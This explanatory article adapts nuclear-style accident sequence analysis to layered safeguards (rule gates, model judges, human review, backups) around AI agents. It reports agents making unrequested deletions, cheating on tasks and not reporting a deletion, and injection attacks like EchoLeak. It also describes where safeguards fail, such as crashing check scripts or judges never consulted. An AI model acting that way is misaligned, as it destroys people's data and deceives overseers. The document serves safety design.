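# Failure sequences and layered safeguards in multi-step AI agent systems

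## What accident sequence analysis is, and the agent system used as the example

Accident sequence analysis is a way to work out what can happen after a failure in a system with several protections, any of which may also fail. The analyst starts from one failure, considers whether each protection works or fails, in the order they respond, and traces every path to a safe or unsafe end. With enough data, the analyst can also estimate how often each path will occur. Nuclear engineers developed the method for power stations, and since 2025 several groups have proposed using it, or closely related methods, for AI.

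An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools that change things outside it. Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, contrast agents with chatbots, which only respond to a prompt. An agent breaks an objective into parts, acts over many rounds of decision, and alters records, workflows or machinery with little or no human approval at each step. This makes agents useful, but it also means a mistake can take effect at once. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, points out that a single call can delete a production database (the live one a business runs on) or post a secret key in a public code repository.

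Companies that deploy agents therefore check proposed actions before they run. In the common arrangement that Yang describes, the first check is a rule gate, which automatically compares the action with fixed written patterns, such as the text of known deletion commands. Then one or more language models, called model judges, read the action and return a verdict. Sometimes a person reviews whatever gets through. There may also be backups and permission limits that keep the agent out of some systems. All of these are safeguards, meaning anything people put in place to stop a dangerous action or limit its harm.

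The safeguards act at different moments, so a dangerous action reaches them one after another. The reviewer sees only what the automated checks did not block, and the backup is needed only after some data has been lost. Whether a later safeguard matters therefore depends on what the earlier ones did. An accident sequence shows this dependence, which a list of safeguards with a score for each would leave out.

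### A fire, a sprinkler and an alarm

The vocabulary is easiest to learn from a familiar example. *Event Tree Analysis*, Rausand's lecture slides on reliability engineering, describes a plant that has an explosion once every hundred years on average. Four in five explosions start a fire. The plant's sprinkler system fails in 1 out of 100 fires, and its fire alarm fails in 1 out of 1,000.

The explosion is the initiating event, the first failure in the sequence, and it creates the need for the safeguards to act. An accident sequence is one path from that event through the success or failure of each safeguard, and its end state is the condition it ends in. An event tree is a diagram that branches at each safeguard to show all the sequences that can follow one initiating event. Rausand's tree has five sequences, which also fit in a table.

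| Fire starts? | Sprinkler | Alarm | End state | Times per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | not needed | not needed | No fire | 0.002 |
| Yes | works | works | Controlled fire, alarm raised | 0.0079 |
| Yes | works | fails | Controlled fire, no alarm | 0.0000079 |
| Yes | fails | works | Uncontrolled fire, alarm raised | 0.00008 |
| Yes | fails | fails | Uncontrolled fire, no alarm | 0.00000008 |

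Each figure in the last column is the product of the values along its path. For the worst case, that is 0.01 explosions a year × 0.80 × 0.01 × 0.001, or once in about 12.5 million years. An uncontrolled fire with the alarm ringing is a thousand times more frequent, so an owner would consider improving the sprinkler before buying a second alarm.

For the multiplication to be correct, the alarm's figure has to be its chance of failing *given* that there was an explosion, a fire started and the sprinkler did not work. Reliability engineers call this a conditional failure probability. Rausand's example uses 1 in 1,000 whether or not the sprinkler worked. If an uncontrolled fire tended to burn through the alarm's cable, that figure would be too low when the sprinkler failed, which is when the alarm matters most.

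The sprinkler's 1 in 100 chance of failure may come from test records, if the owner has enough of them to count failures directly. If not, a fault tree can estimate it from the probabilities of the causes. The tree starts from one safeguard's failure, here "no water reaches the fire", and works backwards to the combinations of causes that could produce it. Suppose that water fails to arrive if someone has left the supply valve shut, or if the main pump and the spare pump both fail. The invented probabilities are 0.006 for the shut valve, 0.05 for the main pump failing and 0.08 for the spare failing. If the pumps fail independently, both fail with probability 0.05 × 0.08 = 0.004. Adding the valve's 0.006 gives 0.010, or 1 in 100. The exact figure is slightly lower, because the valve could be shut and both pumps could fail at the same time.

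An event tree maps the possible consequences of a failure, while a fault tree maps its causes. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that analysts of complex systems usually combine the two, using an event tree to lay out the sequences and a fault tree for each branch to calculate the probability that the safeguard fails.

### Frequency and probability

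The fire example uses two kinds of number. The explosion has a frequency of 0.01 per year. The sprinkler has a probability of failure on demand of 0.01 per fire, which is the chance that it does not work when needed. The two figures happen to be equal, but a frequency is a count over time and can be larger than one, while a probability has no time unit and cannot be larger than one.

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a guide for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), defines frequency as the average number of occurrences per unit of time and warns against reading it as a timetable. If a power station loses its outside electricity supply with a frequency of 0.05 a year, the losses are 20 years apart on average, but two could still happen in one winter.

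In an event tree, the initiating event has a frequency, and every branch after it has a probability. Multiplying the frequency by the probabilities along a path gives the frequency of the end state. An analyst who puts "the reviewer misses three a year" on a branch has entered a frequency where a probability belongs. The error goes unnoticed until the number of tasks doubles, when the reviewer's misses should rise to about six a year but the tree still has three.

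### From reactors to AI

Siu and colleagues trace the general framework to a 1967 proposal by Farmer, who wanted reactor analysts to consider a wide spectrum of accidents and the likelihood of each, instead of classifying them as credible or incredible. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed the first comprehensive application, the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). None of the about 50 large commercial reactors then running in the United States had ever released a significant amount of radioactivity, so the team had no accidents to count.

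Rasmussen's study reasoned about sequences of failures. A large release of radioactivity requires the fuel to melt, which in almost every case takes a first failure and then further failures in the systems that should shut down or cool the reactor. About 60 people worked on the study over three years. They drew event trees containing thousands of paths and used fault trees to estimate each system's chance of failure from data on pumps, pipes, valves and operators' mistakes. In the NRC's glossary entry *Event tree*, every sequence ends in either safe recovery or core damage. Rasmussen's team estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year.

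That number drew heavy criticism. In *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short history of the project, the NRC itself says that limited data made the calculations uncertain, and that the executive summary presented the low probabilities with an assurance that hid this uncertainty. The outside committee that the NRC set up in 1977 nevertheless praised the methodology. The study also changed what engineers paid attention to. They had concentrated on the rupture of a large pipe, but Siu and colleagues recount that a small break could contribute more to the risk, as could human error and common-cause failures, in which two or more safeguards fail for one shared reason. The NRC adopted a formal policy of using such analyses in 1995. The method is still current practice; the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) issued a revised guide, *Development and Application of Level 1 Probabilistic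 Safety Assessment*, in 2024.

Probabilistic risk assessment is the wider discipline of working out what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. In April 2025, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues proposed applying it to general-purpose AI in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, while acknowledging that some of the method does not transfer. An engineer can assess a power grid by combining the known failure rates of its generators, lines and transformers, but a neural network cannot be divided into components with their own failure rates, and its behaviour can change with each round of training or each release. They therefore ask assessors to place likelihood and severity in broad bands, often an order of magnitude wide, rather than give exact probabilities.

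Two papers by overlapping teams centred on the organisation SaferAI followed in December 2025. Touzet and colleagues review the classical techniques, including event trees and fault trees, and sketch how each might apply to advanced AI. Their event tree starts with the release of a model that can devise convincing phishing schemes and ends, on its worst branch, with a widespread power failure. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) calculate risk as the frequency of the events that start a sequence, times the probability that the whole sequence then occurs, times the harm that results. They developed the method on cyber attacks, where the initiating event is a person deciding to attack with AI's help. An agent's own error is a different kind of initiating event, but the same formula applies.

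*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026), which came from a workshop of 22 experts, gives the most sceptical assessment. It takes the 1975 study as an inspiration but explains why the study's method fits AI poorly without significant adaptation. Classical analysis assumes that people can identify and specify most failure modes in advance, but language models work in open-ended settings, their decision logic is opaque, and they can fail in ways that hide the error.

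This objection seems strongest for a general-purpose model that anyone may use for anything. A single company's agent is narrower, with a known set of tools and safeguards, and the company can log every action it proposes. The analysis can start at the proposed action without explaining the reasoning behind it, much as Rausand's tree starts at the explosion. But the company has to count how often the agent proposes something dangerous, because it has no parts list from which to derive the rate, and a new version of the model can change that rate suddenly. Some failures are also hard to see in a log. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) cautions that an agent can fail silently, and that the consequences of an early bad decision may appear only many steps later.

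Karim and colleagues come closest to this narrower use. They trace a failure path through one system, such as a warehouse robot or a banking agent, and measure a safeguard by how much it lowers the probability of catastrophe within a set time. Their scores are useful only for comparison, not for estimating actual losses.

### The example deployment

Suppose a company runs an operations agent that resizes servers, changes settings, clears old files and so on. It does 10,000 tasks a year, and each task ends in one change to the production systems. In 1 of every 1,000 tasks, the agent proposes to delete production data that nobody asked it to delete. This proposal is the initiating event, and it occurs 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 times a year.

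Ten proposals a year is an average. If the proposals arrive independently and at a steady rate, the chance of at least one in $t$ years is $1 - e^{-10t}$. That is about 17.5 per cent for any given week. The chance of a whole year without one is roughly 1 in 22,000.

The company and its rates are invented, but coding agents routinely issue deletion commands. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) describes a developer who found 19 recursive deletion commands, which remove a folder and everything inside it, in their own session logs. A rule-based script blocked 13 of them. Many such commands are legitimate cleanup, so the count shows that agents readily attempt deletion but doesn't measure how often they do so wrongly.

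Four safeguards stand between the proposal and a lasting loss:

1. A rule gate compares the proposed change with its written patterns and can block it.
2. A model judge reads the proposed change and can also block it.
3. A human reviewer must approve every change that neither automated check has blocked. That includes any escalation, meaning a verdict that neither allows nor blocks an action but passes it to a person.
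4. If the deletion goes ahead, staff restore the data from a separate backup within four hours.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) separates prevention controls, which act before a failure, from recovery controls, which act between the failure and its consequences. If the failure is the deletion, the two checks and the reviewer are prevention controls, and the backup is the only recovery control. A safeguard's success criterion is the minimum it must do, and by when, to count as having worked. The backup's criterion includes the four-hour limit, so even a successful recovery may leave the business without its data for most of an afternoon.

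| Quantity | Value | Kind of number | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 10,000 a year | frequency | assumed |
| Agent proposes an unrequested deletion | 0.001 per task | probability | assumed |
| Initiating events | 10 a year | frequency | product of the two rows above |
| Automated checks miss the deletion | measured rates | probability | Yang's test results |
| Reviewer approves a dangerous action | 0.30 per action reviewed | probability | assumed |
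| Restoration fails or takes over four hours | 0.05 per deletion | probability | assumed |

The miss rates for the automated checks come from Yang, who ran a rule gate and several model judges on the same 560 actions that deserved a block and recorded which actions each one missed. Applying those rates here is an assumption, because people or language models wrote the actions for the test, and a real agent's mistakes may be easier or harder to spot. Yang has no data on human review, so the reviewer's 30 per cent is not based on measurements, and neither is the backup's 5 per cent. Without automated checks, these two rates would leave 10 × 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.15 unrecovered deletions a year, or one in a little under seven years. A company analysing its own agent would want to replace both rates with figures from its approval records and restoration drills.

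## Choosing the unsafe end states and the initiating events

The figure of 0.15 unrecovered deletions a year means little until the company has defined "unrecovered deletion". Staff might recover the data after five hours, or recover everything except that morning's orders, and people could reasonably disagree about whether either case counts. The analyst settles the definition first because the list of initiating events depends on it.

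The IAEA counts an event at a reactor as an initiating event only if it can lead to core damage, either directly or when the systems meant to respond fail. An analyst must therefore define core damage before deciding which events belong on the list. The unsafe end states for an AI agent likewise need to be defined first. If lost data is the only one, ordering 500 unneeded servers is not an initiating event, but it becomes one if the company adds "unplanned spending above $50,000" as an end state. Fixing the end states early also makes it harder to make a bad result look better afterwards by stretching the time limit from four hours to eight.

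### Definitions that two people can apply

End states should be defined so that two people reading the same logs agree on how a sequence ended. "Serious data loss" is too vague for that. Reactor analysts often assume core damage once the metal cladding around the fuel passes a set temperature, or once the coolant has been too low to cover the core for a prolonged time. The company can use a similarly indirect criterion by comparing the records in its live database with those in the latest backup.

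The IAEA also wants criteria for a safe stable state, in which every safety function the situation requires has succeeded. For an agent, the sequence is over only when the task is closed. Blocking a deletion leaves the data intact, but the state is not stable if the agent is still running with the same permissions, because it may try another command a minute later.

| End state | Test | Verdict |
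|---|---|---|
| Action stopped | The deletion never ran, and the task is closed with no further proposal waiting | Safe |
| Data deleted and restored within four hours | Within four hours of the deletion, the live system again holds everything in the latest backup, and applications can read it | Safe, after an interruption |
| Data deleted and not restored | Four hours after the deletion, some of that data is still missing or unreadable | Unsafe |
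| Harmless task needlessly stopped | A safeguard blocked a change that the person responsible for the task confirms was correct | No data lost, but work lost |

The time limit starts when the deletion runs. If it started when somebody noticed, a deletion that went unnoticed for a month would count as safe if the restoration took only an afternoon. The test also requires restoring only the latest backup, so a "restored" database may lack whatever customers entered after that backup, and the company has to decide whether that loss is acceptable. Data restored in the fifth hour falls in the same unsafe state as data that is never restored. If the difference matters to the business, the analyst can split the state in two, as reactor analysts sometimes define several degrees of core damage.

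Needless stops belong in the table because, without them, a design that blocks everything would look best. About 9,990 of the company's 10,000 yearly tasks end in a harmless change. If the safeguards wrongly stopped 1 in 100 of these, they would stop about 100 harmless tasks a year, or ten for every dangerous proposal. Unlike the others, these sequences start with a failure of the safeguard itself. Reactor analysts already treat such failures as initiating events. The IAEA's list, for example, includes an emergency cooling system that starts injecting water when it isn't needed.

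Needless stops also give people a reason to weaken the safeguards. Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 developers of agent products at IBM, and 12 of them described a trade-off between reducing risk and keeping the agent useful. One said, "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is". If a company never counts needless stops, its staff may quietly loosen the rule gate to get their work done.

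### Finding what can start a sequence

The IAEA recommends combining several methods of searching for initiating events, because this gives more confidence that the list is complete. Two of these methods involve reasoning in opposite directions.

Forward reasoning starts from what the agent can do. The analyst lists every tool and permission and asks what would follow if the agent used it on the wrong target, in the wrong amount or at the wrong time. Part of the list for the operations agent might look like this.

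| Permission | Wrong use | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Clear old files | Picks a folder that a live database uses | Data loss within seconds |
| Resize servers | Leaves a server with too little memory | An outage, probably with no data lost |
| Change settings | Shortens the period for which storage keeps files | Data loss days later, with no deletion command |
| Change settings | Turns off the backup | Nothing visible until the next deletion |
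| Change settings | Opens a private folder to the public | Leaked data |

Backward reasoning starts from a harm, such as "production data is gone and nobody asked for its removal", and lists everything that could cause it. Some of these causes will already be in the table. Others may not be, such as overwriting a file with an empty one, or destroying an encryption key, which leaves every record in place but unreadable. An analyst going through the tools one by one could easily miss the key because it doesn't look like data.

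Whichever direction the analyst takes, the IAEA says the list should include partial failures as well as complete ones, because partial ones can also add significantly to the risk. An agent that deletes one table out of forty may do more lasting damage than one that deletes the whole database, because people take longer to notice.

A bow-tie diagram shows both directions on one page. The unwanted event sits at the knot in the middle, with its causes to the left and its consequences to the right. The analyst writes the controls that might prevent the event between the causes and the knot, and the controls that might limit the harm between the knot and the consequences. The choice of event for the knot determines which side each safeguard falls on. Only the backup is on the right if the knot is the deletion, but all four safeguards are on the right if it is the agent's proposal, as in the example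 deployment.

Lee and colleagues used the diagram as an interview method. In hour-long remote sessions, each developer chose one risk that their team had already tried to mitigate and placed it at the centre. They added possible causes, such as agent errors, tool failures or unexpected user behaviour, and then the controls meant to address them. They did the same for consequences, such as security incidents or lost trust.

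Several risks raised in the interviews could go on the operations agent's list. Ten of the 35 developers worried about harm to the tools and systems an agent can reach, and 14 about leaks of personal data or intellectual property. A cybersecurity team had flagged one developer's agent for "trying to find and delete root folder", the folder that contains everything else on a machine. As controls, 15 developers restricted the agent to predetermined actions or responses, 14 added checks on its actions or outputs, and 7 had a person confirm or revise what it proposed. Some designed the agent's actions to be reversible. Lee and colleagues found that many of these controls work by removing the freedom that made the agent useful.

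The study covers one company, and its bow-ties began with risks that the teams already knew about, so it can't show how well the diagram uncovers unknown ones. Nine developers said agents were too new for their organisation to have established practices or expertise, so they relied on their own judgment. They also noticed threats to their product more readily than wider harms, such as lost jobs. That is a reason to include people from outside the product team in the backward reasoning, such as those who answer to customers whose records disappear.

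### Learning from incident records

Past incidents can reveal events that nobody had thought of, and they also show what causes failures. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts these causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. System factors come from how developers built the agent: its training data and learning methods, its standing instructions, and its scaffolding, the code that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors belong to the particular job, such as a vague request, an overly broad permission or a web page containing hostile text. Cognitive errors are observable faults in how the agent noticed, understood, decided or acted, though the term does not imply that the agent has a humanlike mind.

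A hypothetical deletion shows how the factors connect. The scaffolding cuts off the end of a long folder listing (a system factor). The request says only "clear out the old stuff", and the agent has permission to delete anything on the disk (contextual factors). The agent then overlooks that a database is using one of the folders (a cognitive error) and deletes that folder. An incident report that recorded only "agent deleted data" would not show that the same kind of deletion could happen whenever a listing is long.

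Public records rarely include that much detail. Ezell and colleagues examine EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. Ezell and colleagues could not determine from public information whether Copilot had failed to recognise the instructions as hostile or had recognised them and complied anyway. An investigator would need the activity logs, the model's written reasoning and the documentation of Copilot's defences to find out. The written reasoning would still be imperfect evidence, because it does not always match how the model reached its output.

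Public incident databases draw on news articles and voluntary reports, which rarely include this material. The company's own logs are a better source, as long as they record the full inputs and outputs, the exact model version, and the state of each tool before and after the agent used it.

### Deciding which events can share a tree

The search usually turns up more events than anyone wants to analyse one at a time, so the analyst groups them. Under paragraph 5.34 of the IAEA's guide SSG-3 (Rev. 1), events can share a group only if four properties are the same or very similar. "Credited systems" are those the analyst counts on to respond.

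| IAEA condition | In agent terms |
|---|---|
| The accident progression following the event | The same harm develops, in the same order and at about the same speed |
| The success criteria for the credited systems | Each safeguard has to achieve the same thing by the same deadline |
| The event's effect on the availability and operation of those systems, including signals that trigger or block them | The events trigger the same checks and leave the same safeguards working |
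| The response expected from operating personnel | The reviewer faces the same kind of decision, and staff follow the same recovery procedure |

These conditions separate a deletion command from the shortened storage period in the earlier table, although both destroy files. A rule gate that checks for deletion commands would not detect the changed setting, and the files would be lost days later. A deletion that also wipes the backup needs its own group too, because the initiating event removes one of the safeguards.

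When the events in a group differ slightly, the IAEA tells the analyst to apply the strictest success criteria that any of them requires. It also warns against groupings that make the analysis too pessimistic. For example, if an analyst grouped the deletion of an old test log with the deletion of the customer database, the four-hour limit would apply to both, and the analysis would overstate the risk.

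Leakage is easier to misclassify. Suppose the agent might propose either a one-line command that deletes a customer folder or one that copies it to a public web address. Both are unrequested actions on production data, so a hurried analyst might group them under one end state. But after a leak the company still has its data, so restoring a backup doesn't help. Staff have to take the public copy down, replace any exposed passwords and perhaps notify customers. The harm may be small if they act before anyone opens the copy, but this is a different safeguard from restoring a backup and has a much shorter deadline.

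Grouping leaks with deletions understates the risk. Suppose the agent proposes two leaks a year as well as its ten deletions, the reviewer approves 30 per cent of each, and there are no automated checks or other protections against leaks. Grouped together, the events give 12 × 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.18 unrecovered incidents a year. Analysed separately, the deletions give 0.15 and the leaks give 2 × 0.30 = 0.60, because backups can't undo a leak. The total is 0.75, about four times the grouped figure, and leaks make up 80 per cent of it. The grouped analysis would also have encouraged the company to spend on better backups, which can't reduce the larger risk.

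The IAEA's rule for the equivalent problem in a reactor is that analysts should not group pipe breaks that release coolant outside the containment with breaks where the containment would still be effective. The containment is the sealed structure meant to hold in radioactivity.

### Where the frequencies come from

A frequency needs a unit of exposure, which is the unit the analyst uses to count opportunities for the event, such as actions, tasks or years. The example assumes 0.001 unrequested deletions per task. If the agent makes 20 tool calls per task and somebody mistakenly applies that rate to each call, the estimate rises from 10 deletions a year to 200.

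The most useful unit for the rate is the one that the danger grows with. If all ten proposals came from 500 cleanup tasks, the rate would be 0.02 per cleanup task. Doubling the cleanup work would then add about ten proposals a year, while doubling the server resizing would add none. A single rate for all tasks would predict too few new proposals in the first case and too many in the second.

The best source for the rate is a log of every action the agent proposed, including those that a safeguard blocked. If the log included only executed actions, better safeguards would make the agent itself look safer. Even a complete log leaves some uncertainty. If a company counted ten unrequested deletions in one year, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the underlying frequency would be about 5 to 18 a year.

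Collections of user complaints can't fill the gap. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 unverified reports of misbehaving agents. A language model classified 622 of them as involving destructive actions and rated 121 of the 3,607 as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. An analyst could search the collection for initiating events but couldn't calculate their rates from it, because nobody knows how many tasks the reports came from.

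Laboratory tests record the number of attempts. Gray Swan (2026), a security company, launched a public set of safety tests on 1 December and says it pays for them itself. One test in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat while completing ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one example, an agent had to free up space in a file store shared by several programming teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

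Cheating rates vary widely between models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent, the highest rate, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Gray Swan's scenarios give the agent a chance to cheat, and many of the company's 10,000 tasks may not. If every task offered a comparable chance, these rates would give 80 incidents a year for the best model and 6,280 for the worst. If only 1 task in 50 did, they would give 1.6 and about 126. The fraction of 1 in 50 is invented, and the company would have to measure the real one. Even then, the result would count all cheating, including tampering with a score, and not just unrequested deletions. A small rate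 can still matter where chances to cheat are common, and TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's warning that agents meet them many times a day in ordinary work.

The measured rate of cheating also depends on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 11 per cent of the time on CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, and 4.1 per cent of the time on Gray Swan's benchmark. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts an action as cheating if it is a shortcut to the goal and falls outside the task's scope or breaks its explicit rules. AISI's use of the term does not necessarily imply an intention to deceive. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, GPT-5.5 cheated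 in 11.4 per cent of 475 runs.

Instructions can also change the rate. In *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs*, a 2025 test of much older models, all but one of the models cheated when instructed to perform at all costs. An instruction not to cheat produced the most runs with no attempt to cheat. Alex Mallen of the research group Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to ensure that such results are informative outside the settings tested.

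Deletions started by an attacker need a separate estimate. Fakti.bg reports that in Gray Swan's test of malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads, attacks succeeded 2.3 per cent of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3 per cent of the time against NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. To turn either rate into a yearly frequency, the company would also need to know how often attackers try.

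The highest cheating rate among the models is nearly 80 times the lowest, so a company that replaces its agent's model should stop relying on a frequency counted under the old one. It could run the new model on past tasks in an isolated copy of its systems, with its own instructions and tools, and count the deletions that nobody requested. If 3,000 representative tasks produced none, the company could be 95 per cent confident that the rate was no higher than about 0.001 per task, the figure assumed in the example.

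## Defining what counts as success for each safeguard

Suppose the company's records show that at 14:02 the system sent the reviewer the agent's request to delete a folder of customer files. At 14:12, having received no reply, the system deleted the folder. At 14:20 the reviewer opened the request and rejected it. One analyst might log a success because the reviewer recognised the danger, while another might log a failure because the files were already gone. The success criterion has to settle such cases in advance, because the reviewer's assumed failure rate of 30 per cent has no fixed meaning until the analysts agree on what counts as a failure.

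### Starting from the safety function

A safety function is something that has to happen to prevent the harm, whichever system or person does it. The IAEA lists three typical ones for a reactor: stopping the nuclear reaction and keeping it stopped, removing heat from the core, and keeping the coolant circuit intact. The analyst names the functions for each group of initiating events, finds the systems and human actions that can perform them, and writes a success criterion for each system and action.

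The safeguards against the unrequested deletion have two functions. They must prevent the deletion from running and, if it runs anyway, restore the data within four hours. The rule gate, the model judge and the reviewer serve the first function, and the backup serves the second.

People who haven't defined a safeguard's function tend to write success criteria that describe its activity. A software team might say that its rule gate works if it returns a verdict within 50 milliseconds, but the gate could do that for all 10,000 tasks a year without stopping a single deletion.

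The US NRC's *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2013) defines success criteria as the "minimum combination of systems and components needed to carry out the safety functions" after an initiating event. This definition concerns how many safeguards have to work, while the IAEA's guide concentrates on what working means for each one. In the example deployment, any one of three safeguards can prevent the deletion, so the minimum combination is one out of three. The analyst still has to decide whether a gate that issued a warning counts as having worked.

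The NRC explains that a success criterion can specify equipment (one of two pumps), performance (at least half the maximum flow) or timing (start within 30 minutes and run for 24 hours). Its definition mentions only systems and components, whereas the IAEA also asks for a criterion for each human action. The IAEA's version suits an agent deployment better because a person makes the last decision before the deletion runs.

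### What a criterion has to specify

The IAEA asks for the minimum performance that fulfils the function in the particular sequence, and it includes supporting systems such as electricity and cooling water. A model judge likewise depends on the service that runs its language model, and if that service is down, the surrounding software determines the outcome. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes the system that supplied the rule gate for the tests on 560 dangerous actions. Any internal failure in that system, including an unreachable judge, must produce a "review" verdict, which holds the action for a person or a second automated policy.

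Companies can attach checking scripts to Claude Code, a coding agent. According to Anthropic's 2025 documentation, a script blocks an action if it ends with exit code 2, a number it reports when it finishes. Other error codes let the action continue, so a script that crashed while reading an oddly written deletion command could let the command run. The analyst should count a crash as a failure of the safeguard unless a test has shown that the crash stops the action.

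Where a safeguard has several interchangeable parts, the success criterion includes how many must work. Suppose the company assigns two reviewers, who each wrongly approve 30 per cent of dangerous changes, independently. If a change needs both approvals, one rejection stops it, and the deletion runs with probability 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09. If either approval is enough, both reviewers must reject the change to stop it, and the deletion runs with probability 1 − 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.51. Both arrangements use two reviewers, but the second is worse than having one. If the reviewers tended to make the same mistakes, both probabilities would move towards 0.30.

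For human actions, the IAEA defines a time window that opens when people have enough information to act and closes as soon as acting would no longer fulfil the function. Both the diagnosis and the action have to fit within this window.

The company allows four hours for restoring data, but staff have much less time to respond to an alert. Suppose monitoring software reports missing records 50 minutes after the deletion, and copying the data back takes 150 minutes. Staff must start the copy by minute 90, so they have 40 minutes to notice the alert, work out what is missing and choose the right backup. If the database grew by 27 per cent and the copying time grew in proportion, the copy would take about 190 minutes, and staff would have to start it as soon as the alert arrived.

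The window can also differ between sequences. If the deletion ran because the rule gate crashed, a crash alert may bring staff to the problem at once. If the deletion ran because the reviewer approved it, it looks like ordinary work, and the first sign of trouble may be a customer's complaint.

The reviewer's own window opens only when the request contains enough information to judge the change. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) wants approval requests to show a warning from the harness, the program that carries out a model's tool calls, before the agent's description, because a model can attach a calm explanation to a dangerous command. A reviewer who saw only "tidy up temporary files" would have no basis for rejecting the change, even if the review period had started.

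A safeguard may also have to keep working for a certain period, which engineers call its mission time. Reactor analysts have often used 24 or 48 hours. The IAEA wants the period to be long enough that the risk afterwards is negligible, and to include any point when conditions suddenly get much worse.

A block on an agent's action should hold until the task ends, since the agent may try again. In *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, an agent whose action is blocked receives an explanation and proposes a revised action from the same state. The run ends if no action is approved within a fixed number of attempts. Restored data has to last too, so the company might require the restored database to stay usable for 24 hours.

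When an initiating event disables part of a safeguard, the success criterion must be met by the parts that still work. The IAEA gives the example of a break in one of the large pipes connected to a reactor. Emergency cooling water pumped into that pipe is lost, so the analyst can count only the pumps that feed the other pipes. Suppose the company has two backup copies and needs one. If the deletion also removes the first copy, the second has to work. If it also removes the employee login database, staff may be unable to reach any remaining copy in time.

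Finally, the IAEA requires evidence that the stated minimum is enough. Reactor analysts calculate heat and water flow, using data from their own plant wherever possible. For the agent, the company can test its own systems. Timing the restoration of a full-sized database supports the four-hour criterion much better than timing the restoration of a small sample. The company can also plant a deletion in an isolated copy of its systems, have a reviewer reject it, and check that the deletion does not run.

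*Parallax* (2026) presents a system with four levels of checks, the last of which passes an action to a person. In a test of 12 cases, the earlier levels caught eight. The other four reached the last level, where the test software supplied the person's answer, and the system correctly ran or blocked each action. Such a test can show that a rejection takes effect, but not how often a real person would reject a dangerous action.

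The evidence should describe what staff normally do. The IAEA tells analysts not to count on "heroic" actions, or on actions that people have no procedure or training for, unless they can justify an exception. For example, an engineer who happens to have a copy of the database on a laptop might be able to restore the company's data once, but the analyst should leave that copy out of the backup's success criterion.

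### Criteria for the four safeguards

With these parts specified, the criteria for the example deployment might read as follows.

| Safeguard | Action covered | Required response | Deadline and duration | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule gate | Any unrequested deletion of production data, however the agent writes it | Returns "block", and the deletion does not run | Before the deletion runs, and until the task closes | The gate's verdict, matched to a tool log with no such deletion |
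| Model judge | The same deletions, if the rule gate did not block them | Returns "block", and the deletion does not run | Before the deletion runs, and until the task closes | The judge's verdict and model version, matched to the tool log |
| Human reviewer | The same deletions, if neither check blocked them, including escalations | Rejects that particular change, and the deletion does not run | Before the deletion runs, and until the task closes | The time of the decision and the request's identifier, matched to the tool log |
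| Backup | Any unrequested deletion that ran | Staff restore everything in the latest backup, and applications can read it | Within four hours of the deletion, and for 24 hours afterwards | Times, record counts and a test of the applications |

A weaker criterion for the rule gate would be "the gate flagged the deletion". AgentTrust can return four verdicts (allow, warn, block and review), and Yang specifies that actions with an allow or warn verdict can run, so a deletion can get a warning and still go ahead. Claude Code also lets companies attach a check that starts after a tool has run, and a flag from that check would come too late to prevent the damage.

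The criterion "The gate blocked every command on its list" has a less obvious weakness. It covers only commands the gate already recognises, so the gate could hardly fail. The initiating event should determine which actions the criterion covers. If that event is a deletion, the gate has failed when the agent empties a database with a command that isn't on the list.

Recognising the danger is too weak a success criterion for the judge, because the software acts on the verdict, and a language model can write a paragraph about the risk of data loss and still return "warn". The action also has to reach the judge. AgentTrust consults its optional judge only when the rules leave the case unclear. If the rules return "allow", the judge never receives the action, so its chance of failing in that sequence is 100 per cent, whatever its score in a separate test. In the example deployment, the judge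 reads every change that the gate has not blocked.

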